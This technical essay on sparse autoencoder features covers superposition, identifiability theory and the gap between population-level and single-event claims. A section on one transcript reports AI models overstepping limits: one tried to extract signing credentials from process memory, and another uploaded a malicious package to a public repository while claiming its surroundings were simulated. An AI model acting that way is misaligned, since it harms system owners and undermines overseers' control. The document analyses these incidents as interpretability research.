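# Population-level and instance-level claims from sparse feature codes

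## Sparse codes and the four kinds of claim drawn from them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, using the numbers inside a network as well as its inputs and outputs. Much of the work on language models breaks these internal numbers into a short sum of parts, called features. People then give each feature a meaning, such as "French text" or "an error in code". Researchers draw two kinds of conclusion from these features. Some are about the model in general, for instance that it has an internal representation of French. Others are about a single event, for instance that the model represented a particular word as French, or gave a particular answer because the text was French.

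### Hidden vectors and feature directions

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes it through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a list of numbers for each token, often a few thousand long, called the hidden vector (many papers call it an activation vector). Each layer adds its output to this vector.

It would be convenient if each number in the list stood for one concept. Mostly this is not so, and single units inside a network tend to respond to several unrelated things. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set out the picture that most later work assumes instead. A concept corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden vectors, and when several concepts are present their directions add up:

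$$h \approx z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots + z_m d_m$$

Here $h$ is the hidden vector, each $d_i$ is a feature direction of length one, and $z_i$ is the amount of that feature on this token. If $d_1$ stands for "the text is in French", then $z_1$ should be large on French tokens and zero elsewhere.

This is the linear representation hypothesis. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, in which every concept works this way, from a weak version, in which only some do. They find good support for the weak version and a fair number of counterexamples to the strong one. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah argues that the important part of the hypothesis is that features add and scale, and that a single feature might still need several dimensions. One direction is enough to illustrate a concept as simple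 as "the text is in French".

### Superposition

A space of 2,000 dimensions can hold only 2,000 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model plainly uses more concepts than that. But the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. According to the superposition hypothesis, models use these directions to represent many more features than they have dimensions.

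Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in a toy network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

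The drawback is interference, which is easy to calculate for the pentagon. Suppose one corner stands for "the text is in French" and the next for "the text is about cooking", so their directions are 72 degrees apart. An English recipe with only the cooking feature present, in the amount 1, has a projection (the dot product of the hidden vector with the feature direction) of cos 72° ≈ 0.31 on the French direction. A French text with French present in the amount 1, and an equal amount of a feature two corners away, at 144 degrees, has a projection of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 on the same direction. The French text therefore has a smaller projection on the French direction than the English recipe does. Directions in a real model overlap far less than this, though there are far more of them.

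Sparsity makes the arrangement workable, because features interfere little with one another if only a few are present on any one token. Barez and colleagues point out that superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis, since units that respond to unrelated concepts can arise for other reasons, and the methods described next can find interpretable features even without superposition.

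### How a sparse autoencoder works

If hidden vectors really are sparse sums of directions, one can try to work backwards from a large collection of them to the directions and the amounts. The full set of learned directions is the dictionary, $D$, and the list of amounts for one hidden vector, mostly zeros, is its code, $z$. Older methods ran a separate search for the best code for every vector, which is too slow for language models. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces the search with a small network that computes the code in a single pass. In the formulation that Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, use for several varieties of SAE, the encoder turns the hidden vector into a code and the decoder turns the code back into an approximate hidden vector. With the symbols used above:

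$$a = W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}, \qquad z = \sigma(a)$$

$$\hat{h} = D z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder gives every feature a score $a_i$. The firing rule $\sigma$ then sets most scores to zero, and the result is the code. Each entry of the code is a feature activation, and a feature fires on a token when its activation there is above zero. The columns of $D$ are the feature directions.

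Training adjusts the matrices and the offsets $b$ to make the squared error $\|h-\hat{h}\|^2$ small while keeping the code sparse. This procedure doesn't refer to French or any other concept. People label the features afterwards, usually by looking at the texts on which each feature fires most strongly.

Three firing rules are common:

| Rule | Feature activation $z_i$ | What decides whether the feature fires |
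|---|---|---|
| ReLU | $a_i$ if $a_i > 0$, otherwise 0 | Whether its own score is positive |
| TopK | $a_i$ if it is among the $k$ largest scores on the token, otherwise 0 | How its score ranks against those of all other features |
| JumpReLU | $a_i$ if $a_i > \theta_i$, otherwise 0 | Whether its own score clears a threshold learned for that feature |

ReLU is the oldest of the three in this line of work. It needs a training penalty to keep the code sparse, normally one proportional to the sum of the activations, and this penalty also shrinks every activation. Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe a second problem. The score for French may be high on French text and low on other text but still sometimes above zero there, so a ReLU feature fires on some text that is not French. Lowering the offset removes these false firings but also makes the activation too low when French is present. JumpReLU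 avoids this trade-off because it sets scores below a threshold to zero and leaves higher scores unchanged.

The threshold is still a compromise between accurate reconstruction and few active features. Rajamanoharan and colleagues add a fixed penalty, $\lambda$, to the loss for every feature that fires. Their formula for the slope of the expected loss implies that the threshold settles where a borderline firing reduces the reconstruction error by $\lambda$ on average. A different penalty will therefore give a different threshold, and a borderline token may change from "French" to "not French" even though the language model has not changed.

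TopK does not use the penalty. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, keep only the $k$ largest scores on each token, which lets them set the level of sparsity directly. As a result, a French feature with the same score on two tokens can fire on one and stay at zero on the other, because more of the other features score highly there.

All three rules are in use on large models. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, uses JumpReLU. Its successor for Gemma 3 also uses it, with dictionaries of about 16,000 or 262,000 features, according to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026).

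### The dictionary and the code

An SAE thus yields two things, and they rest on very different amounts of evidence.

Training produces the dictionary once, from a very large sample. Gemma 2 2B, a small model, has hidden vectors of 2,304 numbers. The Gemma Scope dictionaries for it have about 16,000 to about a million directions, and *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports that they were trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million features on 40 billion tokens from GPT-4. A direction for French from such a run draws on many French tokens, so the oddities of individual tokens may average out.

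The encoder computes a new code for each token from a single hidden vector. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and fewer than 300 features fired on an average token. The encoder therefore has to pick a few hundred features out of millions in one pass, and sometimes more than one sparse code fits the same hidden vector about equally well.

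The code also omits some of the information in the hidden vectors. The reconstructions of Templeton and colleagues accounted for at least 65% of the variance in those vectors. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's hidden vectors with reconstructions from their largest SAE, its predictions fell to the level of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power.

### Four kinds of claim

Suppose researchers have labelled an SAE feature "the text is in French". They might use this feature to support any of four claims.

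| Claim | Example | Level | What it needs to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | The model represents French. | Population | Some direction separates the hidden vectors of French text from those of other text over many inputs. |
| Rate | French is active on 4% of tokens, or on more tokens in one group of texts than in another. | Population | The feature's errors are few or of known size or, for a comparison, equally common in both groups. |
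| Token | French was active on this token. | Instance | The feature activation on this one hidden vector is right. |
| Decision | The model replied in French because it registered the text as French. | Instance | French was active on this input, and without it the reply would have been different or less likely. |

A population-level claim is about the model over many inputs, while an instance-level claim is about one token or decision. Barez and colleagues make a similar distinction in tracing a model's computations, between looking for the components behind a capability over a whole dataset and looking for the features behind the output on a single query.

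The claim of representation can hold even when the feature makes many errors. A French feature that misses three in ten French tokens is still decent evidence that the model has a direction for French. Barez and colleagues use a stricter test, counting a direction as a feature only if changing the amount of it also changes related behaviour, such as the language of the reply. Researchers can still run this test over many inputs.

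When a claim is about a single token, other inputs can't make up for a mistake, and the kind of mistake matters. The *Circuits Updates* distinguish a feature's precision, the likelihood that the concept is present when the feature fires (Anthropic calls this "specificity"), from its sensitivity, the likelihood that the feature fires when the concept is present. The claim "French was active here" depends on precision, and "French was not active here" depends on sensitivity. Templeton and colleagues measured precision for a handful of features and reported more difficulty with sensitivity.

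The claim about a decision adds a causal condition. Suppose a prompt is written in French and ends with an instruction to answer in French. The French feature may correctly fire on every token, but the reply may be in French because of the instruction, and would have been in French even if the rest of the prompt had been in Polish.

So a true claim about a decision implies a true claim about activity on that input, which implies that the model represents the concept, but neither implication holds in reverse. We can infer even less about a given token from a rate. If the French feature is active on 4% of tokens, this token may or may not be among them. Templeton and colleagues, whose results included features for deception, gave a similar warning about those results when they distinguished between "knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying".

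### What this means for a report on one transcript

Ordinary wording makes it easy to pass from one claim to another without noticing. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a safety report that accompanies the model, describes a session in which a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. The model did not have the credentials to sign. After the user objected, it searched for them and eventually tried to extract them from the memory of a running program.

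Anthropic wrote of this session that "SAE features indicate that the model represents the security-sensitive nature of these actions". The verb "represents" suggests a claim of representation, which a good direction would be enough to support. But "these actions" are specific steps in one session, and Anthropic next reports that a feature for security risks fires at the first of them, which is a claim about tokens. Anthropic then speculates that the model went ahead "despite this awareness" because a desire to accomplish the user's goals outweighed its assessment of the risk. An assessment can only be outweighed if it played some part in the decision, so this is a claim of the fourth kind. Anthropic marked this explanation as speculation and added that the features gave no clear evidence that the model knew its actions were wrong, but a reader could still easily conclude that the SAE had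 shown all of this.

Instance-level claims are usually the ones that matter to someone reading about a single transcript. In September 2026 Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real computer systems during security tests. The test prompts had wrongly said that there was no internet connection. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while repeatedly stating that its surroundings were simulated. It may have made the bad mistake of taking the real internet for a simulation, or it may have registered that the systems were real and carried on, which would be a different problem and need a different remedy.

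The model can tell real systems from simulated ones, but that does not settle this. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Claude Mythos 5 the outputs from the session one at a time, they labelled 79% of them as coming from real systems. In the session itself, the model's written reasoning clearly identified only about 1% as real. A model can also register a fact without acting on it. Anthropic reran the session from a point just before the model committed to the upload, with added signs that the network was real. The model said that its target might be real in about 88% of these reruns, up from 11%, but it still acted outside the test environment about 45% of the time, roughly as often as before. Only a flat statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route.

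Those figures come from what the model wrote and did. Anthropic also examined the model's hidden vectors with tools other than SAEs, and concluded only that the vectors "weakly suggested" that some of the model's statements were inconsistent with its internal state or more confident than that state.

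## When feature directions can be identified

Researchers can sometimes work out feature directions from hidden vectors alone, without knowing which features were active on any particular token.

### Three directions in a plane

Suppose a model has hidden vectors of only two numbers but represents three concepts: French text, cooking and law. Their directions are

$$d_1 = (1,0), \qquad d_2 = (0,1), \qquad d_3 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(1,1)$$

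An active concept has a positive amount that varies from token to token. A token with only French active lies on the horizontal axis, one with only cooking active on the vertical axis, and one with only law active on the diagonal between them.

If each of three concepts is active on 10% of tokens, independently of the others, then about 73% of tokens have no active concept and sit at the origin, 24% have exactly one, and 3% have two or three. Roughly nine in ten of the tokens away from the origin lie on one of three lines, and the rest fall between the lines. On a scatter plot of several thousand tokens, the lines would be obvious, and anyone could read off their directions without labels.

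A single token is much less informative than the whole plot. A point on the diagonal could be a legal text or a French recipe with equal amounts of French and cooking. But if the amounts vary continuously, they will rarely be exactly equal, so French recipes can't account for a dense line of points there. The line therefore establishes that there is a third direction.

Plotting more tokens doesn't determine the order of the directions, which is arbitrary, or their lengths, since doubling a direction's length and halving its amounts gives the same points. It also doesn't show what each direction represents.

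### Finding the directions without the amounts

Researchers in signal processing studied this problem long before there were language models. In independent component analysis (ICA), one starts with several recordings, each a different mixture of the same unknown signals, and tries to work back to the signals. The standard illustration is a room with several speakers and several microphones. The model is

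$$x = As$$

Here $x$ holds the recordings, the entries of $s$ are the statistically independent sources, and $A$ is the mixing matrix. For a language model, $x$ is the hidden vector, the columns of $A$ are the feature directions and $s$ is the code. ICA is "overcomplete" when there are more sources than recordings, which corresponds to superposition.

Eriksson (2004), in *Contributions to Theory and Algorithms of Independent Component Analysis and Signal Separation*, a doctoral thesis that draws on joint papers with Visa Koivunen, distinguishes three properties such a model can have:

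- It is *identifiable* if any two ways of writing $x$ that satisfy the model's assumptions have the same columns in the mixing matrix, up to order and scale.
- It is *separable* if some matrix $W$ turns $x$ back into independent components, as many as there are sources, and every such $W$ gives the original sources, up to order and scale.
- It is *unique* if it is identifiable and each source also has the same distribution in every valid way of writing $x$, up to a shift and a change of scale.

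A matrix can separate the features only if the columns of $A$ are linearly independent. Three columns in a plane are always linearly dependent, so no matrix can recover the amounts of French, cooking and law from our hidden vectors.

Identification requires much weaker conditions. Eriksson's theorem guarantees it if no two columns of $A$ lie on the same line and no source is Gaussian (normally distributed). The theorem doesn't limit the number of sources, so in principle two microphones are enough to find the mixing matrix for any number of speakers with non-Gaussian signals, which Eriksson calls "rather striking".

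The three-direction example meets these conditions. The directions are 45 or 90 degrees apart, so no two lie on the same line, and we assumed that the concepts are independent. The amount of each concept is exactly zero on 90% of tokens, which is impossible for a Gaussian variable. So the data determine the directions even though they don't determine the amounts on each token.

The example also turns out to be unique. One of Eriksson's sufficient conditions for this is that the matrices $d_i d_i^{\mathsf T}$ are linearly independent and that the characteristic function of each source, $\varphi(t) = \mathbb{E}[e^{its}]$, is never zero. The three matrices are

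$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

and these are independent. As for the characteristic functions, each source is zero 90% of the time, so $\varphi(t) = 0.9 + 0.1\,\psi(t)$, where $\psi$ is the characteristic function of the amount when the concept is active. Since $|\psi(t)|$ is never above 1, $|\varphi(t)|$ is never below 0.8. The data therefore determine how often French is active, though not on which tokens.

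The condition on characteristic functions is needed. Eriksson gives a counterexample that uses our three directions, except that the third has a different length. The sources have characteristic functions that are zero over whole ranges, and two different distributions for the third source produce the same distribution of $x$.

### What a Gaussian source does

Two independent Gaussian sources of equal variance, along perpendicular axes, produce a round cloud of points. The cloud looks the same after any rotation, so the original axes cannot be identified from the points.

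The mathematics behind this uses cumulants, statistics that start with the mean and covariance and, at higher orders, describe finer details of a distribution's shape. The cumulant of order $d$ of $x$ is a sum with one term for each column of $A$, weighted by the corresponding source's cumulant of that order. All cumulants of a Gaussian above order two are zero, so a Gaussian source affects the covariance of $x$ but none of the higher-order cumulants that could reveal its direction.

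With two or more Gaussian sources, identification fails. Wang and Seigal (2024), in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, settled the remaining case of a single one. They count a mixing matrix as identifiable only if the data determine it, up to order and scale, for *every* choice of independent, non-constant sources of which at most one is Gaussian. If no two columns $a_1, \dots, a_J$ lie on the same line, their theorem is that $A$ is identifiable in this sense exactly when

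$$bb^{\mathsf T} \in \operatorname{span}\{a_1a_1^{\mathsf T}, \dots, a_Ja_J^{\mathsf T}\} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad b \text{ is a multiple of some } a_j$$

The rough argument is that the data always determine the columns of the non-Gaussian sources. Only the covariance can supply the last column, which belongs to the Gaussian source, and the covariance is a weighted sum of the matrices $a_ja_j^{\mathsf T}$ with unknown weights. If the span of these matrices contains $bb^{\mathsf T}$ for some other vector $b$, then $b$ may be able to replace that column, with changes in the other sources compensating.

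Our three directions fail this test. A symmetric 2×2 matrix has three free entries, so the three matrices above span all such matrices and every $b$ qualifies. Wang and Seigal use the same example, again apart from the length of the third direction, with $b = (1,2)$:

$$bb^{\mathsf T} = -\,d_1d_1^{\mathsf T} + 2\,d_2d_2^{\mathsf T} + 4\,d_3d_3^{\mathsf T}$$

They construct sources for which the third direction could equally well be $(1,1)$ or $(1,2)$, with exactly the same distribution of data.

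This does not conflict with Eriksson's result, because our concepts are sparse and none of them is Gaussian. But a real hidden vector may contain more than sparse features, and Wang and Seigal remark that a Gaussian source is a natural way to represent noise. If one Gaussian source is present, the data still determine the directions of all the non-Gaussian sources, and only the Gaussian source's direction is in doubt.

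The plane is also an unusually restrictive case. Wang and Seigal show that, for almost every mixing matrix with $I$ rows, identification is possible with up to $I(I-1)/2$ sources and impossible with more than $I(I-1)/2 + 1$, apart from a few exceptions in very low dimensions. For Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, the limit is about 2.65 million, well above the size of the largest Gemma Scope dictionaries.

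Wang and Seigal write that in the overcomplete case "we can no longer recover the sources, but may still recover the mixing matrix". The algorithm in *Overcomplete Independent Component Analysis via SDP* (Podosinnikova, Perry and colleagues, 2019) estimates only the mixing matrix. It uses many observations to estimate the span of the matrices $d_id_i^{\mathsf T}$, searches that span for matrices of the form $bb^{\mathsf T}$, and returns the directions. It does not use sparsity, and it leaves other methods to estimate how much of each direction is present in each observation.

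### Sparsity in place of independence

The weak point of all this for language models is independence. Concepts in text plainly go together: recipes mention quantities, and contracts mention dates. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, do without independence. They assume that at most $k$ features are active in each data point, and that the dictionary meets what they call the spark condition:

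$$As = As', \ \text{with at most } k \text{ non-zero entries in each of } s \text{ and } s' \quad\Longrightarrow\quad s = s'$$

Suppose that no two different codes with at most $k$ active features produce the same vector, and that the data contain enough varied examples of every combination of $k$ features. Then any dictionary of the same size that reconstructs the data exactly, with at most $k$ active features per example, has both the same directions and the same codes as the original, up to order and scale.

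The limit on how many features are active replaces ICA's assumption of independent, non-Gaussian sources. Some combinations of features can be far more common than others, as long as all of them occur. Hillar and Sommer's theorem also proves more than ICA does, because it covers the codes, but it assumes more. The spark condition already requires that a single vector determines its own code once the dictionary is known.

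In our example, the condition holds if only one concept is active at a time, because it then requires only that no two directions lie on the same line. Three tokens are then enough, one on each line. Any dictionary with three directions that uses one feature per token must have a direction along each of these lines, so it must be the original dictionary.

The condition fails with two active concepts because $d_1 + d_2 = \sqrt{2}\,d_3$. $d_1$ and $d_2$ alone can rebuild every hidden vector in the example. So Hillar and Sommer's theorem doesn't cover the 3% of tokens with two or three active concepts, or a dataset that includes them. We can still identify the directions from that dataset, but only because the concepts are independent and non-Gaussian.

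Real models also have more dimensions to work with. The spark condition holds for almost all random dictionaries once the number of dimensions exceeds a constant times $k \log(m/k)$, where $m$ is the number of features. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) use a similar formula to estimate that a million concepts with 100 active at once would need about 920 dimensions. Gemma 2 2B has well over twice that many. But learned directions aren't random, and those for related concepts may be much closer together than random directions would be.

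The amount of data required is a bigger worry. When the amount of each feature is drawn at random, Hillar and Sommer's proof uses $k+1$ examples of every possible combination of $k$ features. For a dictionary of 16,000 features with only three active on each token, that comes to about 2.7 trillion tokens, far more than the 4 to 16 billion used for the Gemma Scope dictionaries. Real tokens have many more than three active features, and some combinations may never occur. This much data is sufficient but not always necessary, and Hillar and Sommer point to computer experiments in which dictionary learning succeeded with less.

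Their theorem also applies only to an algorithm that reconstructs the data exactly. They prove nothing about whether training will achieve this, and they leave noisy data to future work. SAE reconstructions have noticeable error, so the theorem might not apply to an SAE even if the language model met every other condition.

### Whether SAEs find the same directions twice

Nobody has a list of a language model's true feature directions to check a dictionary against. One indirect test is to train the SAE twice, changing only the random starting weights. If the data determine the directions and training finds them, both runs should end with the same dictionary.

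*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares SAEs trained on the same model and data with different random seeds. In a dictionary of 131,000 features trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared between seeds. Features also differed between seeds in several layers of three language models, with two datasets and several types of SAE. ReLU SAEs with the usual sparsity penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs, even at equal levels of sparsity. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a set of SAE features is a useful way of breaking up hidden vectors rather than a complete list of the features the model "truly" uses.

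That conclusion seems right about the list as a whole, but the other 70% of directions could still be correct. Suppose a model has a million features and each SAE has room for 131,000. Two runs could then choose different features simply because neither dictionary can hold them all, and both could be correct about every feature they chose. Alternatively, the data might determine the directions but training might often miss them, or the data might not determine them. Paulo and Belrose's figure is compatible with any of these three explanations.

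Agreement between runs is also weak evidence that they have found the right features. It rules out some accidents of training, but not an error that all runs make for the same reason. Suppose we train an SAE on the earlier plane example with only two features and a very small sparsity penalty. Feature activations can't be negative, so two directions can rebuild every token only if all the tokens lie between them. Of the pairs that meet this condition, $d_1$ and $d_2$ need the smallest activations, so the penalty favours them. Every well-trained run would end up very close to those two, and the seeds would agree almost perfectly. Yet every run would miss law entirely and code each legal text as a mixture of French and cooking.

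### Tests where the directions are known

Testing whether learned directions are correct, rather than whether they agree, requires data generated from known directions. Barin-Pacela and colleagues generated such data from the linear model above, with random directions and amounts between 0 and 1. They used 50 to 10,000 concepts in total, with ten active at a time in most tests. They scored each method by the average correlation between the true amount of a concept and the activation of its matching feature, so a perfect method scores 1.

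They first gave the true directions to an iterative search, an older method of finding codes, which SAE encoders replace. The search scored at least 0.95 at every size, so someone who knew the true directions could recover the codes from the vectors. SAEs mostly scored far lower.

An SAE could fail here because of a poor encoder or a poor dictionary. To separate the two causes, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with the iterative search. The scores barely changed, staying at roughly 0.15 to 0.4. They also ran a classical method that learns its own dictionary by alternating between improving the codes and improving the directions. It scored about 0.75 to 0.95 when there were few enough concepts for it to work. They concluded that the SAE dictionaries "point in substantially wrong directions" and that this limits SAEs more than the encoder does.

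More data did not help the SAEs much. With 100 concepts, the classical method rose from about 0.5 with 100 training examples to about 0.98 with 1,000, while a ReLU SAE levelled off at 0.35 to 0.45, even with 100,000 examples. In this case the data were sufficient to determine the directions, but the SAE did not recover them. With 5,000 concepts the classical method failed too. The average cosine between its directions and the true ones was only about 0.25, an angle of about 75 degrees.

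The paper's headline slightly overstates how much of the gap is due to the dictionary. Its appendix reports that the iterative search closed part of that gap on some measures. With 5,000 concepts and the best sparsity penalty, the score for some SAEs rose from about 0.25 to 0.4. That is still far below what the true dictionary allows, but the encoders evidently contributed to the gap too.

TopK was the main exception, although only its directions were good and its activations were unreliable. With 100 concepts, the average cosine between its directions and the true ones was 0.93, and 90% of its directions were close to correct. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues used this dictionary as the starting point for the classical method, the method needed about five rounds of updates to reach a score that took about fifty from a random start. But only 49% of the features that fired on a given input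 were actually active there, so the odds that any particular firing meant the concept was present were about even.

With 5,000 concepts, only about 3% of the TopK SAE's firings were correct, and under 1% of the ReLU SAE's. The paper's text puts the directions at cosines of 0.2 to 0.35 at this size, so here the dictionary and the activations were both bad. (One figure caption disagrees, and has TopK staying above 0.9 at every size.)

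All of these results on directions come from synthetic data. The concepts had random directions, and the main tests used about 5,000 training examples, whereas SAEs for language models train on billions of tokens. On real hidden vectors, Barin-Pacela and colleagues could only compare how useful the codes were. Across eight text-classification tasks with Gemma 2 2B, classifiers trained on the classical method's codes averaged 95.8% accuracy, compared with 94.6% for those trained on a TopK SAE's codes. The difference is consistent with the SAE having a worse dictionary, but it is small, and classification accuracy doesn't measure the directions themselves.

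The TopK result also gives some reason not to use stability as a proxy for accuracy. Paulo and Belrose found TopK SAEs less consistent across seeds than ReLU SAEs, but on the smaller synthetic problems TopK came closest to the true directions. The two experiments differ too much for a firm conclusion, but they don't suggest that the more repeatable method is more accurate.

A French feature can fire on an English sentence because its activation is noisy even though its direction is right, as was the case for TopK with 100 concepts. It can also do so because its direction is wrong or blends French with something else. The wrong firing looks the same in each case, so showing that the direction is good requires separate evidence, for instance that projections onto it distinguish French from other text over many inputs not used to choose the feature.

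## Why feature activations stay ambiguous when the directions are known

Suppose we have found the three directions in the plane exactly, and we want to know whether cooking was active on one token. The token's hidden vector is $h = (2,1)$.

### One vector, two codes

Two different codes rebuild this vector without error:

$$2\,d_1 + 1\,d_2 = (2,1), \qquad 1\,d_1 + \sqrt{2}\,d_3 = (1,0) + (1,1) = (2,1)$$

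If the code is (2, 1, 0), the token comes from a French recipe, with French active at 2 and cooking at 1. If it is (1, 0, √2), the token comes from a French legal text and cooking is inactive. Both codes have two active features, so we can't choose between them by counting.

The projection on the cooking direction doesn't distinguish the two cases either. It depends only on $h$, so it is 1 in both. In the legal text, the whole projection is interference from law, whose direction is 45 degrees from cooking's.

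The usual tiebreaker is the L1 penalty used to train ReLU SAEs, which is the sum of the amounts. The amounts sum to 3 for the recipe and 2.41 for the legal text, so minimizing the penalty selects the legal text and implies that cooking was absent.

Whether that is a good guess depends on how common the concepts are. Suppose that French and cooking are each active on 10% of tokens and law on only 1%, all independently, and that the amount of an active concept follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. To find the probability of each explanation, we multiply how often that set of concepts occurs by how densely it produces vectors near (2, 1):

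| Active concepts | Share of tokens | Density at (2, 1) | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, cooking | 0.0099 | $e^{-3} \approx 0.050$ | 0.000493 | 0.80 |
| French, law | 0.0009 | $\sqrt2\,e^{-2.41} \approx 0.126$ | 0.000114 | 0.18 |
| All three | 0.0001 | 0.096 | 0.00001 | 0.02 |

(The factor of √2 appears because French and law are not perpendicular, which squeezes their combinations into a smaller area. The last row adds up all the ways of mixing the three concepts to get this vector.)

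So the probability that cooking was active is about 0.82, and minimising the L1 penalty gives the less likely code. The smaller sum favours the legal text, whose density at this point is about 2.5 times as high. But French recipes are 11 times as common as French legal texts, and the penalty doesn't include this difference in frequency.

Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues make this kind of hidden assumption explicit in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026). Building on work by Lubana and colleagues, they treat SAE training as a search for the most probable code, given Gaussian noise and a prior proportional to $\exp(-\lambda R(z))$, where $R$ is the sparsity penalty. With an L1 penalty, this prior is the same for every feature, common or rare. The codes of different tokens are also independent under this prior, so a page of recipe around our token does not make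 cooking more likely, except through context already in the hidden vector. On synthetic image data with known dictionaries, their SAE recovered concepts better in 288 of 300 settings when it also used neighbouring patches of the image.

The answer depends on the base rates. If law were as common as the other two concepts, the probability that cooking was active would fall from 0.82 to 0.32, even with the same vector and directions. The two answers are equally likely when law is active on about 4.6% of tokens.

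More data can't remove this ambiguity. As the previous section showed, the distribution of hidden vectors in this example determines the directions, the base rates and the distributions of the amounts. Someone with unlimited tokens could therefore calculate the 0.82 exactly. But cooking would still be absent from 18% of the tokens at this point in the plane, and their hidden vectors wouldn't distinguish them from the rest.

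### When sparsity makes the code unique

In many dimensions the position is often much better. A dictionary that meets the spark condition from the previous section allows at most one code with $k$ or fewer active features for any vector. The name comes from a dictionary's *spark*, the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent, and the condition holds if

$$\operatorname{spark}(D) > 2k$$

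If two different codes of this kind rebuilt the same vector, their difference would involve at most $2k$ features and rebuild the zero vector. That is impossible if every set of $2k$ directions is linearly independent. Our three directions have a spark of 3, so they meet this condition with one active concept but not with two.

Spark has two drawbacks. Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that it is usually intractable to compute. It also leaves no margin for error, since two codes might produce vectors that are different but almost identical. The restricted isometry property (RIP) provides that margin. A dictionary satisfies it at order $s$, with constant $\delta$, if

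$$(1-\delta)\,\|z\|^2 \;\le\; \|Dz\|^2 \;\le\; (1+\delta)\,\|z\|^2$$

for every $z$ with at most $s$ non-zero entries. In other words, every small set of directions is close to perpendicular, so that sparse codes keep roughly their length when the dictionary turns them into vectors. Comparing two codes with $k$ features each requires order $2k$. Any $\delta$ below 1 makes the code unique, and a smaller $\delta$ keeps the vectors of different codes further apart.

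A unique code can still be hard to find. A large dictionary has too many combinations of features to test them all, so researchers use per-token solvers. One is the iterative search from the previous section's synthetic tests, which minimises reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty. Another, orthogonal matching pursuit, chooses the feature with the largest projection, subtracts its contribution and repeats, refitting the amounts of all the chosen features at each step. For $h = (2,1)$, the largest projection is on law, at 2.12. Subtracting it leaves $(0.5, -0.5)$, on which only French has a positive projection. Refitting gives French 1 and law √2, so this method also chooses the legal text.

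According to *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026), L1 minimisation finds the right code when the RIP constant $\delta$ at order $2k$ is below $\sqrt2 - 1 \approx 0.41$, and small amounts of noise then cause only small errors. Only one sparse code fits under this condition, so base rates no longer matter.

Random directions satisfy RIP with high probability if there are enough dimensions. Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimated that a million concepts with 100 active at once need about 920 dimensions, which is $k\ln(m/k)$ with a constant of 1. In their simulations, recovery began to succeed at a constant of about 2, which would mean about 1,840 dimensions. With that constant, Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions would be enough for roughly 130 active features out of a million. This is the right order of magnitude for real SAEs, but it leaves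 little margin for the ways a language model's directions differ from random ones.

### Why a projection needs more room than a solver

The 920 dimensions are enough only for someone who uses a nonlinear method such as L1 minimisation. Reading every concept off by projection takes far more. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish linear representation, in which the hidden vector is a sum of feature directions, from linear accessibility, in which a dot product with some fixed vector returns the amount of each feature to within an error $\epsilon$. They prove that linear accessibility for every code with $k$ active features requires a number of dimensions proportional to at least

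$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{m}{k}$$

and that $k^2 \log m$, times a constant that depends on $\epsilon$, is enough. The square comes from the worst case, in which all $k$ active features interfere in the same direction. To keep the total below $\epsilon$, each one's contribution has to be below $\epsilon/k$, and directions that close to perpendicular take up a lot of space. For a million concepts with 100 active, Barin-Pacela and colleagues put the requirement at about 20,000 dimensions, again with a constant of 1. They give 4,096 as a typical size for a hidden vector.

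Vompa points out that the worst case is rare. On a typical input, some interference is positive and some negative, so much of it cancels. For random directions, a number of dimensions proportional to $k\log m$ is enough with high probability. The constants are large, though. Vompa's formula gives about 15,300 dimensions for all million projections for an input to be within 0.5 of the truth, with a 1% chance of failure and no noise.

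A rough calculation for Gemma 2 2B shows how interference makes activations ambiguous. Suppose the model represents a million concepts as random directions in 2,304 dimensions, with 100 active on each token, all at strength 1. The interference on each projection then has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{100/2304} \approx 0.21$. If we count a concept as active when its projection is above 0.5, we catch about 99 of the 100 active concepts on a token, along with about 8,200 inactive ones. Raising the threshold to 0.9 cuts the false positives to about 8, but we miss about 32 of the active concepts.

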